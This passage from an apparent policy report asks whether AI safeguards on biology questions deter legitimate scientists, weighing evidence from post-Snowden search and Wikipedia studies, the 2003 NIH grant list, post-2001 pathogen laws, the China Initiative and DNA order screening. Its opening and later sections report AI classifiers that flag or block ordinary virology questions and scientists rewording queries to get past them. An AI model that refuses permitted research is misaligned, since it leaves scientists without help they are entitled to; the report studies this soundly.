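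The academic in Brazil argued more broadly that scientists there already have less access to computing, specialised software and laboratory materials than those in richer countries. AI could make up for some of that, so a broad block on biology does the most harm to the people with the fewest alternatives. The Nigerian researcher similarly feared that safeguards would most affect scientists who study the diseases of their own regions. More researchers have good reason to ask about a dangerous virus in a country where Lassa fever is endemic.

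Both arguments are plausible, but they rest on individual experience, and no one has published figures comparing refusals or access by country. The American immunology student ran into the same obstacle as the virologist in Taiwan, even though the student's department paid for the account. This suggests that access depends more immediately on whether a researcher's institution holds an eligible account, and that country matters mainly because it affects whether the institution has one. The Nigerian laboratory got help from a model with looser restrictions and did not need an institutional account.

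## Did people search and read less after the Snowden revelations?

Nobody has yet tracked what scientists stop asking AI systems, so the closest large-scale evidence comes from 2013. On 6 June of that year, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents included slides about PRISM, a programme that collected users' data from nine technology companies. The NSA had already been doing this for years, so researchers could study the effect of the public learning about it by comparing what people looked up before and after that week.

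Two well-known studies found that people looked up sensitive topics less after the Snowden revelations. The study of Google searches gives fairly good evidence of a modest fall in the United States. The study of Wikipedia is more famous and its headline figures are larger, but much of the drop it found probably had other causes.

### Google searches that might bring trouble

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked weekly Google searches for 282 terms throughout 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Some came from a list of words that Department of Homeland Security analysts tracked on social media. Others, suggested by young people at a start-up centre in Massachusetts, were embarrassing but unrelated to security. The last fifty were Google's top searches of 2013.

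The Homeland Security list includes words as harmless as "agriculture", so the researchers needed a separate measure of how risky each term seemed. They asked nearly 6,000 people online to rate one term each, or about 20 people per term. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how likely they were to get in trouble if the US government found out about the search, and the average was only 1.55. They also answered questions about trouble or embarrassment with an employer, a relative or a close friend. The table shows some of the terms closest to weapons and to biology.

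| Search term | Rated chance of trouble with the government |
|---|---|
| pipe bomb | 4.00 |
| nerve agent | 3.21 |
| sarin | 2.89 |
| anthrax | 2.76 |
| ricin | 2.60 |
| smallpox | 1.79 |
| H5N1 (a bird flu virus) | 1.60 |
| virus | 1.40 |
| vaccine | 1.20 |
| ebola | 1.17 |

In the simplest version of the analysis, any term rated above the average counted as sensitive. That put H5N1 in the same group as pipe bombs, though it would have been on the borderline if one rater had scored it a point lower.

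The researchers then modelled the search volume for each term in each country and week:

search volume = β × (sensitivity × after 6 June) + term effect + country effect + week effect + error

The term effect accounts for some terms always being more popular than others, and the country effect accounts for similar differences between countries. The week effect removes anything that raises or lowers all searches together, such as a holiday. β then measures how much more the sensitive terms changed after 6 June than the other terms did. This is a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period.

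Across the eleven countries, searches for terms that might bring trouble with the government fell by about 2.1 points relative to other search terms, on an index from 0 to 100. The fall was 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 elsewhere. The paper describes the overall fall as roughly 10%, but 2.1 points is 16% of the average term's score of 13.3, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

Users outside the United States also cut back on searches that might get them into trouble with a friend, but Americans did not. Tucker gave "eating disorder" as one example in a letter published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). She also wrote that she had expected to find no effect, while Marthews, who ran a campaign group, had thought there might be one.

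Some accounts of the study give a fall of 5%, because the results changed between versions. Marthews and Tucker (2014) released the first version in March, and in a letter a month later Tucker put the fall at around 5% for government-sensitive searches in the United States. The 10% in the 2015 version covers all eleven countries. In that version, searches fell more steeply in the United States than elsewhere, so the American estimate had probably grown too.

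### Was it fear?

Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012, as if the revelations had come that June, and found no change, so the fall was not just something that happens every summer. When they looked at only the five weeks before and after 6 June 2013, the American fall was almost as large as over the full year, at 2.0 points instead of 2.2 for each step on the rating scale. In the other countries it was smaller and barely significant.

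The full-year comparison has a serious flaw, which makes the ten-week one more important. The full-year comparison group included the fifty top searches of 2013, many of which were popular because of events after June. Searches for "royal baby", "iphone 5s" and "government shutdown" were bound to rise in the second half of the year, because Prince George was born in July, the iPhone 5s went on sale in September and the US government shut down in October. Those increases would make other terms appear to fall. The 2012 check could not reveal this because these terms were not yet in the news. The ten-week comparison avoids most of the problem because it stops in mid-July.

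It is harder to rule out other news as a cause of the drop. On 15 April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people, and that same week the authorities intercepted a letter to President Obama that contained ricin. Searches about explosives and poisons must have been unusually high that spring and would have fallen back by summer even without Snowden's revelations. The researchers controlled only for the number of news stories about the NSA and Snowden in each country and week. That number is the same for "pipe bomb" as for "red sox", so it cannot explain why searches for one fell more than searches for the other. The estimates with and without this control are identical to three decimal places.

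Google also reports only an index scaled against all searches, not the number of searches for a term. The index for "anthrax" can fall because fewer people search for anthrax or because more people search for other things. Even if the 10% drop is right, it could mean that one person in ten stopped searching for these terms or that everyone searched for them slightly less often.

Some people may have moved their searches to another service. Marthews and Tucker thought this was too rare to matter, because DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. But searches for nerve agents are also a tiny share of Google's traffic, so if people moved mainly their sensitive searches, even a small shift could account for a good part of the fall.

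In *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, the biostatistician Thomas Lumley (2014) raised another problem with the first version, noting that searches in other private categories had fallen by a similar amount. He concluded that either something else explained the falls or "people are worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn". The 2015 version partly answers this for Americans. When the model includes both ratings, the American fall is limited to terms that might bring trouble with the government, as one would expect if people feared the government.

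The objection still stands for the other ten countries. When Marthews and Tucker split terms into above and below average, searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell almost four times as much as searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with a friend. When they used the full rating scale instead, the fall associated with trouble with a friend was larger. They suggest that foreign users reacted instinctively to realizing that their searches were not private, but an unrelated change that reduced all sensitive searches would produce much the same pattern. The foreign estimate also gives China and South Korea, where few people used Google, as much weight as Britain.

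### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

Penney's study, which found that traffic to sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, used a newer edition of the same Homeland Security list. It covered the 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched keywords in the list's terrorism category, from "Dirty bomb" and "Jihad" to "Nigeria" and "Pirates". These articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. A separate group of 415 people rated the topics. On average, they thought reading about the topics was unlikely to get them into trouble (1.95 out of 5), but said they would be somewhat more likely to avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring people online (2.62).

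Penney analysed the monthly totals as an interrupted time series. This method fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between the lines and the difference in their slopes:

views = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × after + β3 × months since the event + error

Here β0 is the level at the start, β1 is the monthly trend before June 2013, β2 is the jump or drop in June, and β3 is the change in the monthly trend from then on. A chilling effect should make β2 negative, and if the effect deepens over time, β3 should be negative too. The method is useful when an event affects everyone at once and so leaves no comparison group, but it assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the event.

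The study contains several different percentages, depending on what one compares.

| Articles | Comparison | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Average month before and after | 19.5% |
| All 48 on terrorism | Sudden drop in June 2013 | over 30% |
| 47, without "Hamas" | Sudden drop in June 2013 | just under 25% |
| 30 rated most sensitive | Sudden drop in June 2013 | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security | Sudden drop in June 2013 | 19% |
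| 34 on infrastructure | Sudden drop in June 2013 | 2% |
| Whole English Wikipedia | Sudden drop in June 2013 | 15% |

The 20% figure in Common Dreams (2016) and many other reports comes from the first row, which compares averages. Reports of a fall of nearly 30% start from the peak just before the revelations, which The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, put at 3.0 million views a month. A fall from that peak back to the earlier low of 2.2 million is 27%.

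The evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out the Hamas article. That article had about 72,000 views in a typical month, but 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. With it included, the study found a sudden drop in June 2013 but no significant change in the trend afterwards. Without it, views rose by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. Penney had a good reason to exclude the article and reported both results.

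### How much of the drop was about surveillance?

Penney accepts that some of the drop was unrelated to terrorism, because views of the whole English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% in June 2013. Subtracting that from the 25% drop for the 47 articles leaves about 10%, so even on Penney's figures, more than half of the sudden drop was part of a general decline.

The fall also depended little on how sensitive an article was. The raters considered the four most popular articles, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, among the least risky. Penney removed these and other low-rated articles to get the group of 30. Subtracting the results for the 30 from those for the 47 leaves 17 articles, nearly all of them low-rated. Their views fell by about 23%, compared with 26% for the 30 most sensitive. If fear of surveillance had caused most of the drop, views of articles like "Dirty bomb" should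 have fallen far more than views of articles like "Nigeria".

Views of articles on domestic security, such as those on the Coast Guard and the Secret Service, fell by 19%. The paper describes this fall as not statistically significant in its text but marks it as significant in its results table. The standard errors on this fall and on the 26% fall are each about 7 percentage points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Penney's case is stronger after a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's views to resemble the last month's. With that correction, views of the terrorism articles still fell by 25%, while views of the security articles did not change significantly. Views of the infrastructure articles hardly fell even without the correction, but people who read about bridges and electrical grids may be quite different from people who read about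 the Taliban.

The time of year is a likely alternative explanation. Students use Wikipedia heavily, and many stop when term ends, which would affect articles about countries and political movements more than most. Penney's equation doesn't adjust for the season, and the data include only one earlier summer, which isn't enough to establish what normally happens in June. With only 17 months of data before the revelations and 15 from June 2013 on, a few unusual months can also move either trend line a long way.

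### The argument in court

These weaknesses came up in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought against the NSA. Penney, the foundation's expert witness, presented the Wikipedia results in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018) as evidence that surveillance had deterred readers. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond.

Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, found that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013 and two had it in May. He concluded that the revelations could not have caused those articles' declines in views. This argument is weaker than it sounds because monthly views fluctuate, and an article that peaked in March can still lose readers suddenly in June.

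But the same count supports a better argument, that interest in terrorism was probably already falling from an unusual high when Snowden's documents appeared. Eighteen of the articles peaked between January and April 2013, compared with about six if the peaks had been spread evenly over the 32 months. Total views, excluding the Hamas article, were highest in April, the month of the Boston bombing. Salzberg points out that the model tests for a single break in June 2013 and does not estimate when the change began. It would therefore count some of a decline that had started in April as an effect of the revelations.

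Other points in the declaration are less convincing. Salzberg objects that half of the monthly totals fall outside the model's 95% confidence band, but such a band normally shows the uncertainty in the trend line, and individual months can lie well outside it. He also objects to adding up articles with very different patterns. Penney (2019) replied in *Second Penney Declaration* that interrupted time series normally use aggregate data, and that Salzberg had drawn all 48 articles on a scale so large that most of their lines were invisible. Penney is right that adding them up is standard practice, but a few popular country articles then dominate the total.

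Salzberg also extended the data to November 2018 and found no long-term decline from the level before June 2013. This is evidence against a permanent effect, but perhaps only weak evidence. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, points out that Penney counted only desktop views while readers were moving to their phones. Wikimedia publishes figures from 2015 onwards that include phones, and if Salzberg used those, the added mobile readers could hide a lasting fall.

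The move to phones could also explain part of the downward trend Penney found after June 2013, but probably not all of it, because the most popular articles, presumably counted in the same way, did not show a similar decline.

Salzberg was working for the government and Penney for the organisation suing it, so each had a side to support. But the criticisms can be checked against the published figures, and the ones about timing are correct. Some readers may well have avoided these articles out of fear, but the data can't show how many, and the number is probably much smaller than a 20% or 30% fall suggests.

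### A small rise in interest in privacy

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015, *Communications of the ACM*) examined whether American web users did more to protect themselves between May 2013 and January 2014. In the week after the revelations, the share of Bing users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. By comparison, searches for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day Prince George was born.

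Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23% but were back to normal or below by the second week. Use of Tor, a system that hides which sites a person visits, rose by up to 10% in the third to fifth weeks, or at most 15,000 extra users in the country. Preibusch concluded that the public's interest had faded quickly even though the press kept covering the story.

This study, which people often cite as evidence against a chilling effect, measured the use of Tor and privacy settings, not whether people avoided sensitive searches. Someone who is nervous about searching for "anthrax" can simply not search for it, and that would not show up in those figures. The two findings are compatible because frightened people don't necessarily become interested in privacy tools. Still, if the revelations had seriously alarmed a large share of the public, one would expect more than a brief rise in Tor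 use.

Surveys give higher figures. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015), 34% of Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes said they had taken at least one step to hide or shield their information from the government. About 17% said they had at least somewhat changed how they used search engines, and 13% said they had avoided certain terms online. Writers seem to have been more cautious. Marthews and Tucker cite a November 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, in which 28% of the members who replied said they had censored themselves.

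A presentation by the Wikimedia Foundation cites a 2017 survey in which 78% of American internet users said that government surveillance chilled their online speech. The gap between that figure and Pew's 13% is far too large to reflect a two-year shift in public opinion, so it must come largely from how the questions were worded. Pew's figure is more useful here because it refers to a specific thing people said they had done, and it is at least compatible with the fall in Google searches.

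Experiments might have settled whether fear was the cause, but few exist. Penney describes a 2013 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert that found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people behave more conventionally. Participants had some choice over whether to be exposed, so those most worried about it could have opted out.

Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, argue that studies of this kind let governments "move on from the question of whether a chilling effect exists". That conclusion is premature for Wikipedia, but it seems fair for American searches on Google, where the fall was sudden, greatest for the riskiest terms and visible within five weeks.

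### From anonymous readers to scientists with accounts

AI screening could deter a scientist more than PRISM deterred the average reader. People can read about the Taliban on Wikipedia without logging in, and the page looks the same whether or not anyone is watching. A virologist using an AI assistant usually has an account in her own name, and she may see a notice when a classifier flags her question. Marthews and Tucker (2017) accept that open surveillance of one person sends a stronger signal than secret surveillance of everyone, and they compare the open kind to a driver suddenly noticing a police car. A flag on a particular question is closer to open surveillance of one person.

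On the other hand, a virologist needs the answer for her work. Most people who look up dirty bombs are only curious and lose very little by not looking, so even a slight worry can stop them. The Hamas article suggests what happens when people have a stronger reason to read. In July 2014, more than a year after the revelations, it had about 17 times its usual number of views, even more than during the war of November 2012. The 2014 war was much longer, so this doesn't prove that fear had gone, and many of the readers may never have been worried. But the wish to know what was happening easily outweighed whatever caution there was. A virologist with a grant deadline is probably more like those readers than like someone who is only curious about dirty bombs, although she also has a career to lose.

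The people who rated Google searches thought that looking up sarin or ricin might bring trouble but that looking up ebola or vaccines almost certainly would not. If scientists initially share these expectations, toxicologists would hold back more than virologists. But Fable 5's classifier also treats virology as sensitive, so a virologist might ask freely at first and become cautious only after a few of her questions are flagged. Neither Snowden study could detect that kind of learning, because Google and Wikipedia kept providing the information people looked for.

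Even a severe effect on scientists would not show up in totals like these. Suppose 50,000 people read an article about a virus each month and 500 of them are researchers. If all 500 stopped reading it, views would fall by 1%, far less than they normally vary from month to month.

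## Have scientists changed their research under scrutiny before?

A few researchers have directly studied scientists who were receiving unwelcome attention from politicians, investigators or funders. Many of the scientists changed how they described their work. Fewer dropped a topic, and in one field research grew after the scrutiny began.

Scientists in all these episodes faced new rules, prosecutions or threats to their funding as well as monitoring, and each of these pressures could change behaviour in its own way. The table separates them for the three best-studied American episodes.

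| Episode | Who was watching | Rules | Prosecutions | Research money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants on sex and drug use, 2003 | Members of Congress and a lobbying group | No change | None | No grant withdrawn |
| Laws on dangerous pathogens, 2001 and 2002 | Government inspectors | Registration, background checks, secure laboratories | One famous case, under other laws | Rose |
| Ties to China, from 2018 | Justice Department and a research funder | Stricter enforcement of disclosure rules | About two dozen academics | Suspended for some |

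### A list of grants in Congress

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, including four for studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October several members of Congress asked the NIH to justify ten grants, but a committee staffer mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and withdrew no money.

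Two to three years later, Kempner (2008, *The Chilling Effect*) interviewed 30 of the researchers about what they had changed, then surveyed all 162 people whose grants critics had named. Of the 82 who replied, 51% had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".

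About a quarter went further. About 7% had redesigned a study to make it less sensitive, for instance by studying married couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. Another 17% had dropped a study or chosen not to renew one. According to the paper's abstract, a quarter eliminated entire topics, but that figure includes the 7% who only redesigned a study. Four people changed careers. Two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one moved abroad and one left academic research.

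The 80 people who did not reply may have reacted differently. If none of them had dropped anything, the share who did would fall from 17% of respondents to about 9% of everyone named. Kempner thinks the results could be biased in either direction, because three people refused to take part for fear that a court might demand the data, while eight were eager to talk. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger weakness. Scientists constantly adjust their plans to suit funders, and respondents had to remember which changes they had made because of the controversy. Kempner accepts that the study cannot prove cause and effect.

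The researchers' stated plans were a poor guide to what they did. A quarter said the controversy had made them more likely to look for money outside the NIH, but all but eight of the 82 had already sent the agency another application. They needed large grants, which only the federal government offered. About one in ten felt only pride at being on the list and said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the work, yet they also censored themselves.

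Researchers reworded their grants partly out of fear, but also as a sensible precaution, because most assumed that the coalition had found their grants by searching a public NIH database for keywords. NIH staff often recommended the rewording, which fits Penney's view that people who are unsure how to act look for a norm. The rewording also meant that Kempner could not use the database to check whether the NIH was funding less research on sexuality, because the researchers had removed the words one would search for. Reworded questions would hide a chilling effect in an AI company's logs in the same way.

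### A list of words in 2025

Something similar happened on a much larger scale after the US government released a list of undesirable words in early 2025. *Science under threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) compares what economists wrote before and after the release. Economists at universities that rely heavily on National Science Foundation funding sharply reduced their use of the listed words in sensitive contexts, especially in work on gender, race and the environment. This is better evidence than a survey because it doesn't depend on memory. But it measures vocabulary, and economists who stopped using a listed word may still be doing the same research.

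Surveys suggest that scientists changed more than their vocabulary. The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* describes a survey of 280 scientists at 131 universities, drawn from Arizona State University's SciOPS panel. It asked what they had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers. According to Matias (2026), in *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation*, 47% had reframed their work and 36% had abandoned plans for at least one project. SciOPS reports that 55% had edited keywords in proposals. That figure may be slightly high, because the Conversation article says they "reviewed or adjusted" keywords, which would include people who checked their wording but didn't change it.

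The 36% is about twice the share who dropped studies in Kempner's survey, even though Kempner surveyed only people whom critics had named and SciOPS surveyed scientists in general. Funding probably explains much of the difference. Kempner's researchers kept their grants, whereas just over half of the SciOPS respondents said their overall funding had fallen. The survey question doesn't distinguish scientists who abandoned a project because they were unlikely to get funding from those who feared being singled out.

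Researchers have reported a smaller effect from state laws. In Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026), 20% of researchers said they had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies. The figure was 29% in states with laws on "divisive concepts", a term that mostly refers to ideas about race and gender.

### Anthrax and Ebola after 2001

The closest precedent in biology is the set of rules that the United States adopted after the anthrax letters of 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose and barred some people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from handling the pathogens and toxins on an official list. A second law in 2002 required laboratories to register, submit to inspection and send the government the fingerprints of everyone who needed access. By the end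 of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities, according to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), a review by a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who helped design the original list.

Many scientists expected the rules to drive people out of the field. Dias and colleagues tested this in 2010 by comparing research published before and after 2002 on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and was not on the list. They found that after 2002 scientists published more papers a year on both listed pathogens, new authors entered the field, and more organisations worked together. Research also spread across more institutions, although critics had expected a few large laboratories to take over.

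The most likely reason is that the government greatly increased funding for biodefence in the same years. But the number of papers rose much more slowly than the funding, as Morse describes. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
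| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* blamed the laws for the rise in cost per anthrax paper. Some of that rise must have another cause, because papers on *Klebsiella*, which the laws did not cover, also became more expensive. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and only 1.5 times for Ebola.

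Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research being done, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the expense of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their salaries from grants. When funding jumps, the number of papers per dollar is bound to fall for a while, because a new laboratory costs money years before it produces results.

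Two of the study's findings were less encouraging. More authors left research on the listed pathogens than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*, though Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who had finished their degrees. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists also declined in the part of anthrax research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria, which the new rules should have affected least. Researchers may have avoided foreign partners out of caution even where the law did not require it, but this would be a narrow effect, since collaboration with foreigners on Ebola grew.

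When these scientists were surveyed in 2004 and 2005, over 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, but many worried that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers. Morse also reports that more than one prominent scientist publicly gave up working on the listed pathogens. The scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that many curators had destroyed their microbe collections to avoid registering them. Nobody knows how many collections were lost, or how many would have closed anyway for lack of money.

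The growth in research shows that a large enough reward can outweigh a good deal of paperwork and worry. In Schauer's calculation, the government raised both the risk and B, the advantage of doing the work. The rules may still have deterred some researchers, since the field might have grown even more if the money had come without them.

### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

People in the field often blamed their worry on the case of Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. The FBI investigated, and prosecutors charged him with 69 offences, including smuggling plague bacteria and lying to the FBI. Miller's *Butler gets 2 years in prison* reports that a judge sentenced him in March 2004 to two years in prison for illegally shipping plague samples back to Tanzania and for defrauding his university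 over unrelated work for drug companies. The judge acknowledged that Butler's research had helped to save millions of lives, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Case of Thomas Butler*.

The Butler case is an example of prosecution and had little to do with the new pathogen rules. The Scientist's *Of Cuffs and Custodians* noted that the first indictment did not accuse Butler of breaking them. Other scientists still took the case as a warning. Four Nobel laureates wrote in support of Butler, and Miller's *Nobel Laureates declare support for Butler* reported that they were concerned about the message the case sent to researchers. In PSU Vanguard's *Bioterrorism case shakes science community*, Paul Keim, a geneticist who advised the government on the anthrax letters, called the case "chilling" and said that laboratory staff now wondered about criminal prosecution whenever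 they did something.

No study seems to have measured whether the case changed anyone's research. Dias and colleagues' figures can't isolate its effect, because Butler's arrest, the new rules and the extra money all came within about two years. If the case had frightened many scientists away from dangerous pathogens in general, research on anthrax and Ebola would probably not have grown as it did. The case could still have affected plague research, which Dias and colleagues did not examine.

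Butler's case might also have made scientists less honest about mistakes. It began when he reported a problem himself, so a researcher who later lost a sample had a reason to say nothing. Laboratories still filed 727 incident reports between 2004 and 2010, according to Morse, 88 for lost material and the rest for accidental releases. But there is no way to tell how many incidents went unreported.

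### Scientists with ties to China

In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 the department had openly investigated about 150 academics and charged two dozen, mostly over undisclosed links to Chinese institutions. One of those charged was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

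Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42% were afraid of conducting research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Of those who wanted to avoid applying, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% thought working with Chinese colleagues would bring them under suspicion. Schauer's theory predicts this fear of honest mistakes, and the scientists who handled listed pathogens had the same worry.

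These percentages probably overstate the harm to Chinese-American scientists as a whole, as the researchers warn. They conducted the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and could not draw a random sample. The survey also asked about wishes, which scientists may not act on. Most of the researchers in Kempner's survey had gone back to the NIH despite their misgivings, and 95% of the Chinese-American scientists who still planned to apply for federal grants said they relied on them.

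In 2018, the NIH began its own investigations by asking universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 it had investigated at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases involved China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used publication records to compare 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had collaborated only with scientists in other foreign countries. If all 214 came from the first group, the NIH investigated about one in 160 scientists in that group.

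The study used difference-in-differences, as the study of Google searches did. In simplified form, the model was:

log(1 + output) = β × (ties to China × 2019 or later) + scientist effect + year effect + adjustments + error

Output is the number of papers or citations a scientist has in a given year. The scientist and year effects work like the term and week effects in the Google study, so the year effect controls for part of the disruption from COVID-19. The adjustments allow for different trends among Asian scientists and among previously more productive scientists.

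Scientists with ties to China published about 2.1% fewer papers in PubMed, the main database of medical research, than the comparison group. They had each been publishing 5.9 papers a year on average, so each lost about one paper every eight years. Citations of their papers fell by much more, about 10.1%. The two groups had followed similar trends until 2018, and the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic.

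The larger figure is harder to interpret because Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the papers became less valuable or other scientists became less willing to cite them. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists in China cited American research less after 2016. Americans with Chinese collaborators presumably had more readers in China, so they could have lost more citations without changing their work.

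Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, who described three causes. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years during an investigation, and one of those had nearly closed a laboratory. Some had lost access to Chinese students, colleagues and equipment. Others had not been investigated but were reluctant to start projects with Chinese partners, in case a reporting mistake brought intense scrutiny, and several were changing their research direction as a result. Only this last group shows a chilling effect, and the publication figures combine the effects of all three causes.

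The decline was no larger at universities where the press had reported an investigation than at others, which casts some doubt on the idea that fear spread from colleague to colleague. But cases like Chen's were national news, so scientists everywhere may have been equally alarmed.

Flynn and colleagues found a bigger effect when they compared researchers by ethnicity, which they inferred from names. The productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8–11%, and they were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Many of the effects began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative, and extended to people whom investigators were unlikely to target, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and those with no professional ties to China. The researchers conclude that perceived hostility deterred people more than any formal policy did. If so, ending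 the investigations would not remove the whole effect, and the decline is weak evidence about monitoring, because people also faced hostility outside work. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents had experienced insults outside work in the past year.

Some scientists left the country. After 2018, departures of China-born scientists rose by 75%, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University. In Xie and colleagues' data, the number returning to China had already grown three- to fivefold since the late 2000s, as Chinese universities offered more money and prestige. The investigations probably sped up a movement already well under way.

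### Which episode is closest to AI screening?

The 2003 grant list is the closest precedent for prompt screening. The scientists had broken no rule, somebody had apparently picked them out by searching for suspicious words, and none of them lost funding. A virologist whose question triggers a fallback is in a similar position. If scientists react to AI screening as Kempner's respondents did, many will reword their queries and far fewer will drop a topic.

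The share who dropped a study, 17%, is more likely an upper limit than a forecast for AI monitoring, though. Those researchers found their names on a list sent to the agency that funded their work, and they had few other sources of large grants. A virologist who gets a fallback notice gets it privately, from a company that does not fund her, and she can often get an answer from a rival model.

The investigations of ties to China are a better comparison for a scientist who fears a ban. In both situations, suspicion depends partly on country and employer, a few severe cases reach the news, and people who have done nothing wrong worry about being next. The reaction to an AI company would probably be smaller, because it can do much less harm than a federal prosecutor. Even after investigations by both prosecutors and the NIH, the number of papers fell by only about 2%. However, the data end in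 2021, which may be too early to show the effect of projects that scientists chose not to start in 2019.

The pathogen laws are more like trusted access, in which scientists identify themselves and then work under looser restrictions. Most people subject to the laws thought some regulation was right, and the field grew. But the government was also funding the research, whereas AI companies mostly do not fund the scientists they screen.

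Rewording is also a bigger problem with an AI system than it was with a grant application, because a virologist who disguises her question gets an answer to the disguised version. A researcher who described sex workers as "women at risk" in a grant application could still carry out exactly the study she had planned.

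## What burden does DNA order screening put on legitimate customers?

Many biologists already go through screening when they buy DNA. A scientist who needs a gene rarely has to extract it from an organism. She can paste its sequence, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, into a company's website, and the company makes the DNA chemically and ships it to her. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from such synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first private efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment. Most large suppliers now check both what a customer orders and who the customer is.

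The burden seems light for most customers, because software clears about 99% of sequences. It is heavier for people who work on dangerous organisms or cannot easily prove who they are.

### One order, from match to shipment

Suppose the virologist orders the gene for a surface protein of the virus her vaccine protects against, and the virus is on an official list of dangerous pathogens. In the workflow that *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes, the company checks her identity when she opens an account, and her shipping address and payment method when she orders. Software then compares the gene with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

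Her gene matches, so a specialist looks at it. If the match is meaningless, the company releases the order, and she may never know about the review. In this case the match is real, and the company has to decide whether she has a legitimate need for the gene.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reviewer checks a customer who orders synthetic DNA. The reviewer confirms that she works where she says she does, that the institution does life-science research and that her email address belongs to it. The reviewer also searches sanctions lists and looks for publications or patents related to the gene she ordered. If that isn't enough, the supplier may ask her for a grant award or a biosafety approval. It then ships the order, asks for more information or refuses it.

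A virologist at a well-known university who has published on a virus should be able to buy a gene from it. The industry's own protocol lets companies supply genes from regulated pathogens to "bona fide" government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories doing legitimate research, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*. If her answers to the company's questions did not satisfy it, US guidance recommended that the company leave the order unfilled and report it to the FBI. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a white paper for a US commission on biotechnology, noted that no law required the company to do either.

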